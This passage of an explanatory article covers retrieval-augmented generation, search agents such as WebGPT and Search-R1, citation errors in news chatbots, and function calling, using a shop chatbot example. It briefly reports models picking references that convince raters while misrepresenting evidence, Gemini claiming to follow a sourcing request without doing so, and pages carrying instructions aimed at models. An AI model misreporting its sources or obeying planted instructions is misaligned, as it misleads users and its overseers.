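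Newer models are much better at this. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a planted sentence almost anywhere in a million tokens. But finding a sentence that closely resembles the question is easy. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on the same tasks with increasing amounts of surrounding text. The models became less reliable as the input got longer, even on simple tasks. Performance fell faster if the planted sentence shared little meaning with the question, or if the text contained similar but wrong sentences, which are common in legal databases.

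Chroma also asked models questions about earlier conversations, giving them either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. The models did better with only the relevant parts, and The Decoder reports that Chroma recommends choosing and arranging the contents of a prompt carefully. This recommendation suits Chroma's business, since it sells a retrieval database. However, Anthropic gives developers the same warning about its current models, although it charges by the token and has no such reason to discourage long prompts.

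### When the passages do not contain the answer

In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Google, separated two situations that ordinary accuracy scores mix together. Passages are sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite answer, so a wrong answer based on them means the model has misread them. If the passages are insufficient, the model should usually decline to answer.

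Insufficient passages can be worse than none. Google's small model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Related text seems to make a model more likely to answer, even when the text doesn't settle the question. In the same study, a filter decided when to withhold an answer, using the model's confidence and a judgement of whether the passages were sufficient. With the filter, the share of given answers that were correct rose by 2 to 10%.

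Models from 2026 still have this problem. Demir used CaseHOLD, a test in which a model reads an extract from a court opinion and picks which of five holdings (court decisions on a legal point) belongs to the case cited in the extract. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six language models still chose a holding in 38 to 86% of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, did worst.

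Demir used cheap models at low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may well do better. But more reasoning won't necessarily fix the problem. Demir cites a test across twenty datasets in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at declining to answer.

The same experiment included a model called Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of text. It chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the altered items, but it rejected the right one in 26% of the others, compared with fewer than 8% for every language model. A mistaken rejection means an extra search for a lawyer, while a wrong citation may end up in a court filing. Demir found that the number of wrong citations halved when a language model's answer was accepted only if a model like Jev agreed with it.

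### When a passage contradicts the weights

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou studied how models respond when a passage conflicts with what is stored in their weights. They took more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, and changed the correct value in the accompanying passage. Models that had answered correctly without the passage often switched to the false value, some of them in more than 60% of cases. They switched less often when the false value was far from the truth, and more often when they had given their own answer a low probability.

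Preferring the retrieved passage is useful if the collection is up to date. OpenAI's o3, for instance, applied the *Chevron* doctrine in a law school exam although the Supreme Court had overruled it. According to LLRX, the model's training text ended in May 2024 and the decision came in June. Including the decision in the prompt could have corrected the answer. But if the search returns an old case that relies on *Chevron*, the same preference produces an outdated answer with a citation. Because neither its training nor the retrieved text is always current, the model needs the date and status of each document, which the host application has to put in the prompt.

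### Putting the whole collection in the prompt

Some developers propose dropping retrieval and putting every document in the model's context window. This would remove the first cause of error in the 2024 study, since no search could miss a document, but it is impossible for large collections. Practical Law's 90,000 documents would fit in Claude Fable 5.2's window of one million tokens only if they averaged about 11 tokens each.

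Smaller collections do fit. Suppose the policies and contracts of Ana's employer come to 800,000 tokens, and a retrieval system would select 8,000 tokens of them for each question. Assume an input price of $5 per million tokens and the caching rates of most OpenAI models from GPT-5.6 onwards, which are 1.25 times the input price for storing a prompt and 0.1 times for reading it back. For 100 questions asked before the cache expires, the input costs

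| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection, no cache | 100 × 0.8 million × $5 per million | $400 |
| Whole collection, cached | (1.25 + 99 × 0.1) × 0.8 million × $5 per million | $44.60 |
| Retrieved passages | 100 × 0.008 million × $5 per million | $4 |

The ratios don't depend on the assumed price. Caching makes the long prompt nine times cheaper, but the cached prompt still costs eleven times as much as retrieval. The two methods cost about the same per question when the collection is 80,000 tokens, ten times the size of the retrieved passages. The GDPR, at roughly 55,000 words or 73,000 tokens, is smaller than that. If many people ask about a text of that size, saving money is little reason to build an index.

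The long prompt is also slower. If a server reads 20,000 tokens a second, the first word of the answer appears after 40 seconds instead of 0.4. In practice the gap may be wider, because attention makes 10,000 times as many comparisons between tokens for a prompt 100 times as long. A cache removes most of this delay for every question after the first.

The evidence on accuracy is divided. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), Zhuowan Li and colleagues found that models scored higher with full documents than with retrieved passages, by an average of 7.6 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13.1 for GPT-4o. Retrieval did worst on questions that needed several steps or an overview of the whole text, where no single passage resembles the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro also got a perfect score on the small LIMIT test with all 46 documents in one prompt, which supports using long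 prompts.

Yu, Xu and Akkiraju (2024) reached the opposite result in *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models*. They retrieved passages from long books and kept them in their original order instead of sorting them by relevance score. Llama 3.1 70B scored about 47 with 48,000 retrieved tokens and about 34 with the full text of about 117,000 tokens. As they added passages, the score rose and then fell, as one would expect if extra text first supplies missing facts and then distracts the model.

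Both studies used models from 2024, and the best choice probably depends on the model as well as the question. A strong model does better when given all of a short collection, while a weaker one is hurt more by irrelevant text than it would be by a missed passage.

Zhuowan Li and colleagues also tried giving the model the retrieved passages first, and the full text only if the model said the passages didn't contain the answer. This cut the cost by 65% for Gemini 1.5 Pro with almost no loss of accuracy. For Ana's employer, if one question in five needed the full text, each question would use an average of 168,000 tokens instead of 800,000. The method depends on the model noticing that the answer is missing, and in Demir's test even the best language model failed to notice in 38% of cases.

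## WebGPT and its successors: models that run their own searches

The 2020 RAG system searched once, with the user's question as the query, so it couldn't try a different query if the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer. In WebGPT, which OpenAI presented a year later, the model wrote its own queries, chose which pages to open and decided when to stop searching.

### A browser made of text

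*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the host application sent the model a prompt containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a summary of the steps so far. The model returned one command.

| Command | What the host application did |
|---|---|
| Search | Sent the query to Microsoft's Bing and displayed the results |
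| Clicked on link | Downloaded the page and converted it to plain text |
| Find in page | Scrolled to the next place where the given words appeared |
| Quote | Saved the passage as a reference, if it was really on the page |
| Scrolled down, Scrolled up, Top, Back | Moved within the page or returned to the last one |
| End: Answer | Closed the browser and asked for the final answer |
| End: Nonsense, Controversial | Stopped without an answer |

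The model output a line of text such as a search command, and ordinary software contacted Bing, so the model had no more access to the web than GPT-3 had. Output that didn't match a command on the list had no effect, although it counted towards the limit of 100 actions. The list contained no command for filling in forms, so the model couldn't, for example, edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer.

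Each step used a fresh prompt, so after leaving a page the model could no longer see any of it except the quotations it had saved. When browsing ended, the host application sent a final prompt with the question and the saved quotations, and the model wrote its answer from those.

GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so people had to show it how to use them. Contractors answered 6,209 questions with a graphical version of the browser, and Nakano and colleagues trained the model to predict the contractors' commands. Most of the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a forum on Reddit. Contractors also compared 21,548 pairs of answers written by models. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes and each comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 5,100 hours.

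The comparisons served to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If one answer scores one point higher than another, people are expected to prefer it 73% of the time. The best version of WebGPT answered each question 64 times and kept the highest-scoring answer. People preferred this answer to one from a single attempt 68% of the time.

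Human evaluators preferred WebGPT's answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, counting each tie as half. The first comparison is more informative because the contractors had used the same browser and also had to cite sources. Reddit users write for free, and many questions on the forum get only a few hasty replies.

The 56% preference for WebGPT's answers doesn't show that they were more accurate than the contractors'. Raters checked whether the references supported each claim, but were not required to do their own research. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. WebGPT also tended to accept the assumptions in questions. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed,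 it replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

### Why the second query has to wait

Some questions need a fact that only the first search can supply. One example asks in which city and state the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. With WebGPT's commands, a model could answer it like this:

1. It searches for "Curious fragrance", and the host application displays a list of results.
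2. It opens the page about the perfume.
3. It quotes the sentence that names Britney Spears.
4. It searches for "Britney Spears birthplace".
5. It opens her biography and quotes the sentence that gives McComb, Mississippi.
6. It ends the browsing and writes the answer from the two quotations.

A system with one round of retrieval has to find both pages using the original question. The question matches the page about the perfume well, but it doesn't contain the singer's name, so it doesn't point to her biography in particular. A model may have her name in its weights because she is famous. If the singer were obscure, the model would need to read the page about the perfume before it could search for her biography.

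Searching in steps also creates more chances to fail. If each step finds the right page 90% of the time, a two-step search succeeds 81% of the time and a four-step search 66%. An agent that detects a failed search can try again, which improves these odds.

### Training a model with a search engine

WebGPT needed thousands of human demonstrations. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning and puts any search query between two special markers. The host application stops the model there, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, adds the three best passages to the text and lets the model continue.

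The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training maximises

average reward − β · (distance from the original model)

where β limits how far the model can drift from its starting point. Nothing in the formula mentions searching. The model learned to search more often because attempts with useful searches ended in more right answers.

The text of an attempt contains both the model's words and the retrieved passages, and ordinary training would adjust the weights for all of it. Jin and colleagues excluded the passages from the calculation because the model hadn't written them. This raised the average score over seven datasets from 34.3% to 43.1%.

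The next table compares Search-R1 with two simpler methods that use the same model. In the first, the system retrieves passages once. In the second, Search-o1, the prompt lets the model search repeatedly, but the model has not been trained to do so. Each score is the percentage of answers that match exactly.

| Dataset | One retrieval | Repeated search, untrained | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (used in training) | 34.9 | 15.1 | 48.0 |
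| TriviaQA | 58.5 | 44.3 | 63.8 |
| PopQA | 39.2 | 13.1 | 45.7 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step, used in training) | 29.9 | 18.7 | 43.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (multi-step) | 23.5 | 17.6 | 38.2 |
| Musique (multi-step) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 19.6 |
| Bamboogle (multi-step) | 20.8 | 29.6 | 43.2 |
| Average | 30.4 | 20.6 | 43.1 |

The untrained model could search repeatedly, but it did worse than a model given a single retrieval on every dataset except Musique, where they tied, and Bamboogle, where it did better.

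The comparison with one retrieval is somewhat unfair because that system had no training on question answering, so some of Search-R1's advantage must come from training in general. The datasets that Search-R1 had not trained on give a rough idea of how much. It gained 5 to 7 points on the two with simple questions and 14 to 22 points on the three with multi-step questions, so most of the gain on multi-step questions probably comes from searching again.

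Smaller models learned less. The 3-billion-parameter base version that Jin and colleagues trained scored 4.9% on Musique, hardly better than the 4.7% achieved with a single retrieval.

In the perfume example, Search-R1 found the birthplace with its second search, then ran a third for the location of McComb, Mississippi. Jin and colleagues describe the third search as the model verifying its answer. It looks more like a mistake, because the model wrote that it still had to find the city and state, which "McComb, Mississippi" already gives.

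Other attempts went wrong earlier. In one, the model had to name the director of a film with Steve Cochran and the actor who played a sheriff in the series *Bonanza*. It identified the actor as Ray Teal, searched twice with the same words for a film with both men, got the same passage both times, and then guessed Sam Peckinpah. The right answer was Louis King. Some apparent errors come from the exact-match rule. When asked for the title of Weezer's first album, the model correctly answered "Weezer" but was marked wrong because the reference answer was the album's nickname, "The Blue Album".

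### Research assistants and BrowseComp

Google released Gemini Deep Research in late 2024, and OpenAI released its own Deep Research in February 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes both as search agents that write queries, read the results, look for gaps and then produce a report of several pages with citations. Such an assistant may draw on hundreds of web pages, while Search-R1 makes a few searches to find a name.

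OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025 to measure this kind of persistence. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The evidence for each answer is obscure and spread over several pages. GPT-4o with a browsing tool answered 1.9% of the questions correctly, and Deep Research answered 51.5%. As with Search-R1, having a search tool made little difference to a model that was poor at using it. These scores are from 2025, and much stronger models now run the same kind of search loop.

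Live search makes such results hard to reproduce because the web and the search engine both change. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) therefore replaces the web with a fixed collection, which lets researchers change the retriever while keeping the agent the same. The benchmark has 830 of the questions and, according to *CORE* (2026), 100,195 documents, including pages that people confirmed as evidence and others chosen because they look relevant but don't help. Better retrievers raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches an agent needed. Accuracy rose much further when the agents received the right documents directly, so finding the evidence was still a large part of the difficulty.

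A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web, and the earlier LIMIT results suggest that irrelevant documents matter a great deal. *CORE* also tests agents on a version with 553 million documents, about 5,500 times as many.

Small models still fail most BrowseComp-Plus questions. In *CAFE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 4.4% correctly before reinforcement learning with a search tool and 7.7% after it.

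### What repeated searching costs

An agent that keeps all its search results in the prompt gets more expensive with each search, as a long chat does with each message, because the model processes the whole prompt again each time. After 50 searches that each return 5,000 tokens, the prompt has grown to 250,000 tokens, and the model has processed about 6.4 million in total, compared with 5,000 for a single retrieval.

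Caching lowers the cost a lot. With it, the 50 searches cost as much as 925,000 ordinary tokens at the rates used earlier. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, one question costs $4.63 instead of 2.5 cents, which is 185 times as much. The model's own reasoning and the final report cost extra.

A better retriever that halved the number of searches would cut this total to about a third. A simple question also needs far fewer tokens. The three searches about the perfume, at roughly 400 tokens each, come to 2,400.

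WebGPT kept its prompt from growing by starting a new one at each step. With GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, 100 actions could use at most about 205,000 tokens. The best version made 64 attempts at each question, so it could use up to 13 million tokens for each one.

So the extra searches are worth running if the question has several steps or the first results are poor. For a question that one passage can answer, such as a museum's opening hours, they add cost and delay and give the agent more irrelevant text to read.

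### Coding agents that search by keyword

Programming assistants have to find the few relevant files among thousands, and their makers have chosen different ways to do it. According to *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), Cursor and Google's Antigravity build an index of code embeddings in advance and search that. Claude Code and Gemini Code Assist mostly don't use an index. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) calls their method "grep-first", after grep, a standard program that prints every line containing a given string of characters.

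Suppose a programmer asks why customers get refunds late. The agent runs grep for "refund" and finds a function called schedule_refund. It then searches for that name to find where the program calls it, opens one of those files and reads on from there. As in the perfume example, the second query depends on the first result.

Keyword search suits an agent better than a system that searches only once. A single keyword query misses texts that use a synonym, but an agent that gets no results can try another word. Keyword search also works well on code, because a program has to use the same name for a function everywhere. Since grep searches the current files directly, there is no index to go out of date when the agent edits them.

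The disadvantage of grep is that it treats a program as plain text. If the refunds are late because of a setting called PAYOUT_DAYS in a file that doesn't contain the word "refund", the agent has to follow the connection through the code to find it, and each link can take another search. Grep can also return hundreds of matches, which fill the prompt unless the agent filters them. An index takes time to build, but it then returns a short list of passages, though some may be similar to the query without being relevant.

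*Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared the two methods on the same texts in different agent programs, and found that each method's performance depended on the program around the model. Perhaps neither is better in general. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) extends the approach to ordinary documents, giving an agent command-line tools to search the BrowseComp-Plus collection without any index. This is practical for a collection on one's own disk, but an agent still needs a search engine for the whole web because it can't scan every page for each query.

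### News questions: the EBU and BBC study

In benchmarks, each question has one right answer and researchers choose the documents. People also ask chatbots about the news, where facts change by the hour and the model has to choose between good and bad sources. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) examines how well chatbots handle such questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out the study with the BBC.

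In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search assistant Perplexity. They all asked the same 30 questions, across 14 languages, including "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

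The journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. According to DW (2025), one of the broadcasters, they did not know which assistant had written an answer.

Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The most common significant issues were with sourcing (31% of answers), accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

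| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for a large part of the total. Without it, the rates would have been about 34% for any significant issue and 18% for sourcing. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check. For example, it attributed information to NPR, the American public radio network, but none of the 11 sources it listed were from NPR.

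The EBU suggests that the request for the broadcaster's own material may have caused this, since Gemini seemed to claim to follow the request without doing so. If so, the study overstates how often an ordinary user would see the problem. The raters also worked for organisations with an interest in the result. The EBU wants publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work, and its report calls on regulators to act. The report's examples are specific enough to show that the errors are real, but a different group of raters might have called fewer of them significant.

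The assistants did worst on stories that were still changing. 47% of answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own a few months earlier, and the share of its answers with significant issues had since fallen from 51% to 37%. The EBU was still relying on the October 2025 figures at an event in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

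Other tests from 2026 had more favorable results. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots over two weeks in February, with 150 questions a day about that day's BBC reports. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. The questions were multiple-choice and asked about details such as figures and places, which are easier to get right than a full explanation. A correct choice also doesn't show that the links beside it are sound.

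Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is closer to what the EBU measured. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old information as current or gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

### Citations that do not support the sentence

Some wrong citations link to pages that do not exist. In the EBU study, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced such links. The addresses looked right, and some were on the broadcasters' own sites. The models may have guessed them, just as a model may invent a birthday. The host application can prevent this by allowing only links to pages that the model has opened.

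More often the page exists but doesn't contain the claim. Perplexity wrote that a programme of the German broadcaster ARD described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but that description was not in the report Perplexity cited. WebGPT's software made sure that every quotation was on the page, but it did not check the sentences the model then wrote. A person or another model has to read each sentence alongside its source and judge whether the source supports it.

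Estimates of how often this goes wrong vary widely.

- *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of search and research assistants, puts citation accuracy at 40 to 80%, depending on the system.
- A test of 100 research tasks, which *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* summarises, found that pages supported the claims in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.
- Of 98,020 single claims in another audit, about 11% had too little support, according to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026).

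The audits used different questions and different standards of support, so their numbers can't be ranked. As with the legal answers, small error rates add up. Even if 94% of citations are sound, a report with 20 independent citations has a 71% chance of containing at least one bad one.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that as research agents searched more deeply, their links still worked and led to pages on the right topic, but the facts attached to them became less accurate. This fits Chroma's finding that models become less reliable as their input grows. Such errors are harder to notice because a reader who only glances at the linked page will see that it is relevant. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, points out that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

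### Unreliable pages and closed ones

A citation can be accurate and still lead to a bad source. In the EBU study, ChatGPT and Copilot explained why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits with the help of a Czech site that the country's military intelligence had linked to Russian disinformation. Gemini used an eBay listing as a source on Chinese exports. Perplexity passed off a line from a satirical column about Tesla owners as fact. A search engine ranks pages by how well they match a query and by signs of popularity, and neither tells the model that a page is a joke. (Some pages also contain instructions meant for the model, a separate problem that the EchoLeak case illustrates.)

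NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot can compare several pages before it answers, which users of a search engine have to do themselves. But Reporters Without Borders found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets (Euronews, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*, 2026).

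A model may also be unable to read good sources, because publishers can put articles behind a paywall or ask AI companies not to crawl their sites. The model then has to use the sources that remain. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers and found that 58% were Wikipedia. The EBU thinks this may be because Radio-Canada's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

Models sometimes fail to distinguish a page they can't open from one that doesn't exist. ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes told users that the Norwegian broadcaster NRK had not covered a topic, or that its pages couldn't be opened, and then listed NRK links among their results. In Georgia, Perplexity found nothing on the broadcaster GPB's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not.

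## Function calling: how a model asks outside software to act

The shop keeps Ana's order in a private database, so a web search can't find her parcel. To find it or cancel the order, a chatbot has to be connected to the shop's own software. Function calling, also called tool calling, makes this connection. The developer describes functions in the prompt, the model writes the name of one and the values to give it, and the host application runs it.

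### From ReAct to function calling

WebGPT's model could use only the browser commands OpenAI had trained it on. In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method that needs only a prompt. The prompt contains a few worked examples, with a line of reasoning before each command and a result after it. The model continues this pattern for a new question. The host application runs each command and adds the result to the text, as in the later Search-R1. This works with any tool, but the application has to find the command in free text, and a small change in wording can make this fail.

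Researchers at Meta took another route with Toolformer, published in February 2023. They had a language model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict:

min(loss without the call, loss with the call but no result) − loss with the call and its result ≥ threshold

The loss is the usual training error, −log p, for the words that follow. In the sentence "The museum sold 640 tickets at 7 euros and took in 4,480 euros," a calculator result placed before the last figure might raise that figure's probability from 10% to 80%, which would lower the loss by ln 8 ≈ 2.1. A calendar lookup in the same place wouldn't help, so the filter would remove it. After training on the remaining calls, the model could insert its own calls, but it couldn't pass one tool's result to another.

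OpenAI announced the present function-calling interface on 13 June 2023 in *Function calling and other API updates*. It had fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to detect when a request needs a function and to write the call as JSON, a standard text format for data. In a blog post of the same title, Willison called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". Other providers now offer much the same interface with different field names.

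### "Where is my order?"

Ana has logged in to the shop's website and opened its chatbot. The developer has given the model one function, in the format that OpenAI's *Function calling* guide sets out:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_order_status",
  "description": "Returns the status of one of the customer's orders. If the customer has not given an order number, ask for it.",
  "parameters": {
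    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "W followed by four digits"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The part under "parameters" is a JSON Schema, which describes the fields that JSON data may contain. This one allows only one field, order_id, which holds text. OpenAI inserts the whole definition into the prompt and bills it as input. The code that looks up the order stays in the host application.

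Ana types "Where is my order?" The model asks for the number, and she replies "W1047". The model then outputs a call:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_81",
  "name": "get_order_status",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"W1047\"}"
}
```

At this point the model has only written some text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, the model "never runs anything on its own". The host application checks that the function is on its list and that the arguments contain one order number in the right form. It takes Ana's customer number, 5512, from her login session and queries the database:

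```sql
SELECT status, expected_date FROM orders
WHERE order_id = 'W1047' AND customer_id = 5512
```

The application sends the conversation back to the model with the call and its result attached:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_81",
  "output": "{\"status\": \"shipped\", \"expected_date\": \"2026-12-08\"}"
}
```

The model now has the facts in its prompt and writes, "Your order has shipped and should arrive on Tuesday, 8 December." If it had written another call instead, the loop would have continued, as in Codex.

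The customer number in the query protects other customers. If Ana types W1048, another customer's order number, the query finds nothing and the application returns "order not found". If the developer had made customer_id a parameter of the function, Ana could have typed "I am customer 5513" and the model might have used that number. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model supply values that the application already has. If a customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund function needs no parameters, because the application can add the order number in code.

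The database password also stays in the host application, because the model doesn't need it to write a call. The password should give only the access the function needs, which here is permission to read orders.

Some tools run on the provider's computers. Anthropic runs web searches and code for developers who switch these tools on, so their applications receive finished results.

### How models learn to make calls

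A model trained only to continue web pages has seen few function calls in the right format, so providers fine-tune it on conversations that contain them. Some of this training is for particular tools. Anthropic publishes its own schemas for common operations such as editing files and running commands, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful attempts that used them. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, and recovers better from errors.

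*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) compared built-in function calling with ReAct-style commands written as text. Built-in function calling scored higher with all the leading models tested. Among the text formats, letting the model write out its reasoning before each command raised the scores.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model further. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a simulator of business software called Thinkingbox. As with Search-R1, the model is rewarded only for its final result, which here must pass every check. Training in the simulator raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, from 51.7% to 60.8%, and that of a 9-billion-parameter model from 5.7% to 13.3%. Some of the gain may come from practice with the simulator's own tools, so a company with different software might see a smaller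 improvement.

### Forcing valid JSON

Even a trained model sometimes forgets a bracket or misspells a field. Constrained decoding makes such errors impossible. Before each new token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to text that fits the schema and excludes all the others:

p′(t) = p(t) · m(t) / Σ p(s) · m(s)

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 if the schema allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

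For example, a refund function might have a field called refund_to, which the schema limits to "card" or "voucher". Ana has asked for a bank transfer. The model has begun the call and is about to fill in this field (each word counts as one token here).

| Next token | Model's probability | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.60 | 0 |
| card | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| voucher | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| all others | 0.05 | 0 |

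The call is now guaranteed to be valid JSON, but it will be wrong because the constraint has replaced the model's best guess about what Ana wants with something she didn't ask for. The developer could prevent this by adding "other" to the permitted values.

OpenAI calls its version strict mode and recommends always turning it on. In strict mode, developers must mark every field as required. So if the model starts a call to get_order_status before Ana has given her order number, it has to fill in the field and may invent a number that looks right. OpenAI lets developers allow the value null for information that may be missing, so the model can validly leave the field empty.

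Checking a call against the schema also doesn't catch a wrong value in the right format. If the model writes W1074 instead of W1047, the call still matches the schema, and order W1074 may even exist. Only a database lookup can show whether that order belongs to Ana. The documentation for Argo Proxy, a program that passes requests on to language models, therefore tells developers never to trust a model's arguments.

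### Timeouts, repeated payments and other work for the host application

A function may take too long to return a result, so the application needs a time limit. If a lookup times out, the application can try again. Retrying a payment is riskier, because the payment service may have charged Ana's card before the connection failed. If the application reports "timed out" and the model calls the function again, she may pay twice.

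The usual way to prevent duplicate charges is an idempotency key, a unique code that the application attaches to the purchase. The payment service charges only once per key and returns the original result for any repeat request. The key has to be tied to the purchase rather than the model's call, because a second call has a new call_id.

When a tool call fails because its input was invalid, Adobe advises developers to correct the call instead of repeating it. If the system behind the tool failed, Adobe says that trying again after a pause may be justified. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the application should send the error text back to the model, marked as an error. If a call was invalid or incomplete, Claude retries two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. This works best if the error message names the problem, as in "Missing required 'location'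 parameter". The message should leave out passwords and internal addresses, because it becomes part of the prompt.

A model can write several calls in one response, for instance to get the weather in two cities. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* explains that these calls have no order, so the application may run them all at once and match each result to its call by ID. Occasionally one call needs another's result. If Claude asks in one response to create a file and edit it, the edit may fail, and Claude repeats it after receiving the error message.

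Parallel calls cause a worse problem when both succeed but run in the wrong order. If the application ships Ana's order before changing the delivery address, the parcel goes to her old flat and no error appears. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers turn parallel calls off.

Results can also be too long. Returning all 2,000 of a business customer's orders, at 150 tokens each, would add 300,000 tokens to this prompt and every later one. The application can instead return a few fields from each of the ten latest orders. It should include the total number of orders, or the model may treat ten as the total.

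Since 2023, OpenAI has recommended asking the user to confirm any action with consequences outside the chat, such as sending an email or buying something. The application should build this confirmation request from the call's arguments, because the model's summary may not match the call. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes software that runs the loop automatically, and tells developers to write their own loop if a person must approve each action.

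Function definitions take up space in the prompt, and a long list makes it harder for the model to choose among them. OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions. Its newer models can search a larger collection and load definitions only as needed, which helps when an application connects many services through a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol.

### Testing single calls and whole conversations

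*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) describes the best-known test of function calling. Experts wrote some of its functions and prompts, and users contributed others. The grading program compares the function name and arguments in each call with accepted answers, so it doesn't have to run thousands of functions. The benchmark also tests whether a model refrains from making a call when no function fits. The leading models did very well on single calls but had trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results.

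Version 4 of the test gives more weight to these harder parts. According to EvalScope, a toolkit for running such tests, the total is

0.4 · agent tasks + 0.3 · conversations + 0.1 · (expert-written calls + user-contributed calls + calls correctly withheld)

So a model that gets all the single calls right but only half of the agent tasks and conversations scores 65%. In some conversations, the user leaves out a required value, as Ana did with her order number, and the model has to ask for it. The agent tasks involve web search and stored notes.

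τ-bench, from the customer-service company Sierra, grades the outcome of a conversation instead. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 play a customer with written instructions, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging a pet bed. The model under test could talk to this customer, consult the company's rules and call functions that read or changed a database. It passed if the final database was identical to the correct one and its messages contained any required information, for instance the amount of a refund. This is quick and objective, but it can't detect every breach of the rules. A model that returns the bottle without first asking for confirmation can still pass.

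The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, passed 61% of the 115 shop tasks and 35% of the 50 airline tasks. Without the company's rules in the prompt, its airline score fell to 11%, but it lost only about 4 points on the shop tasks, where common sense was usually enough.

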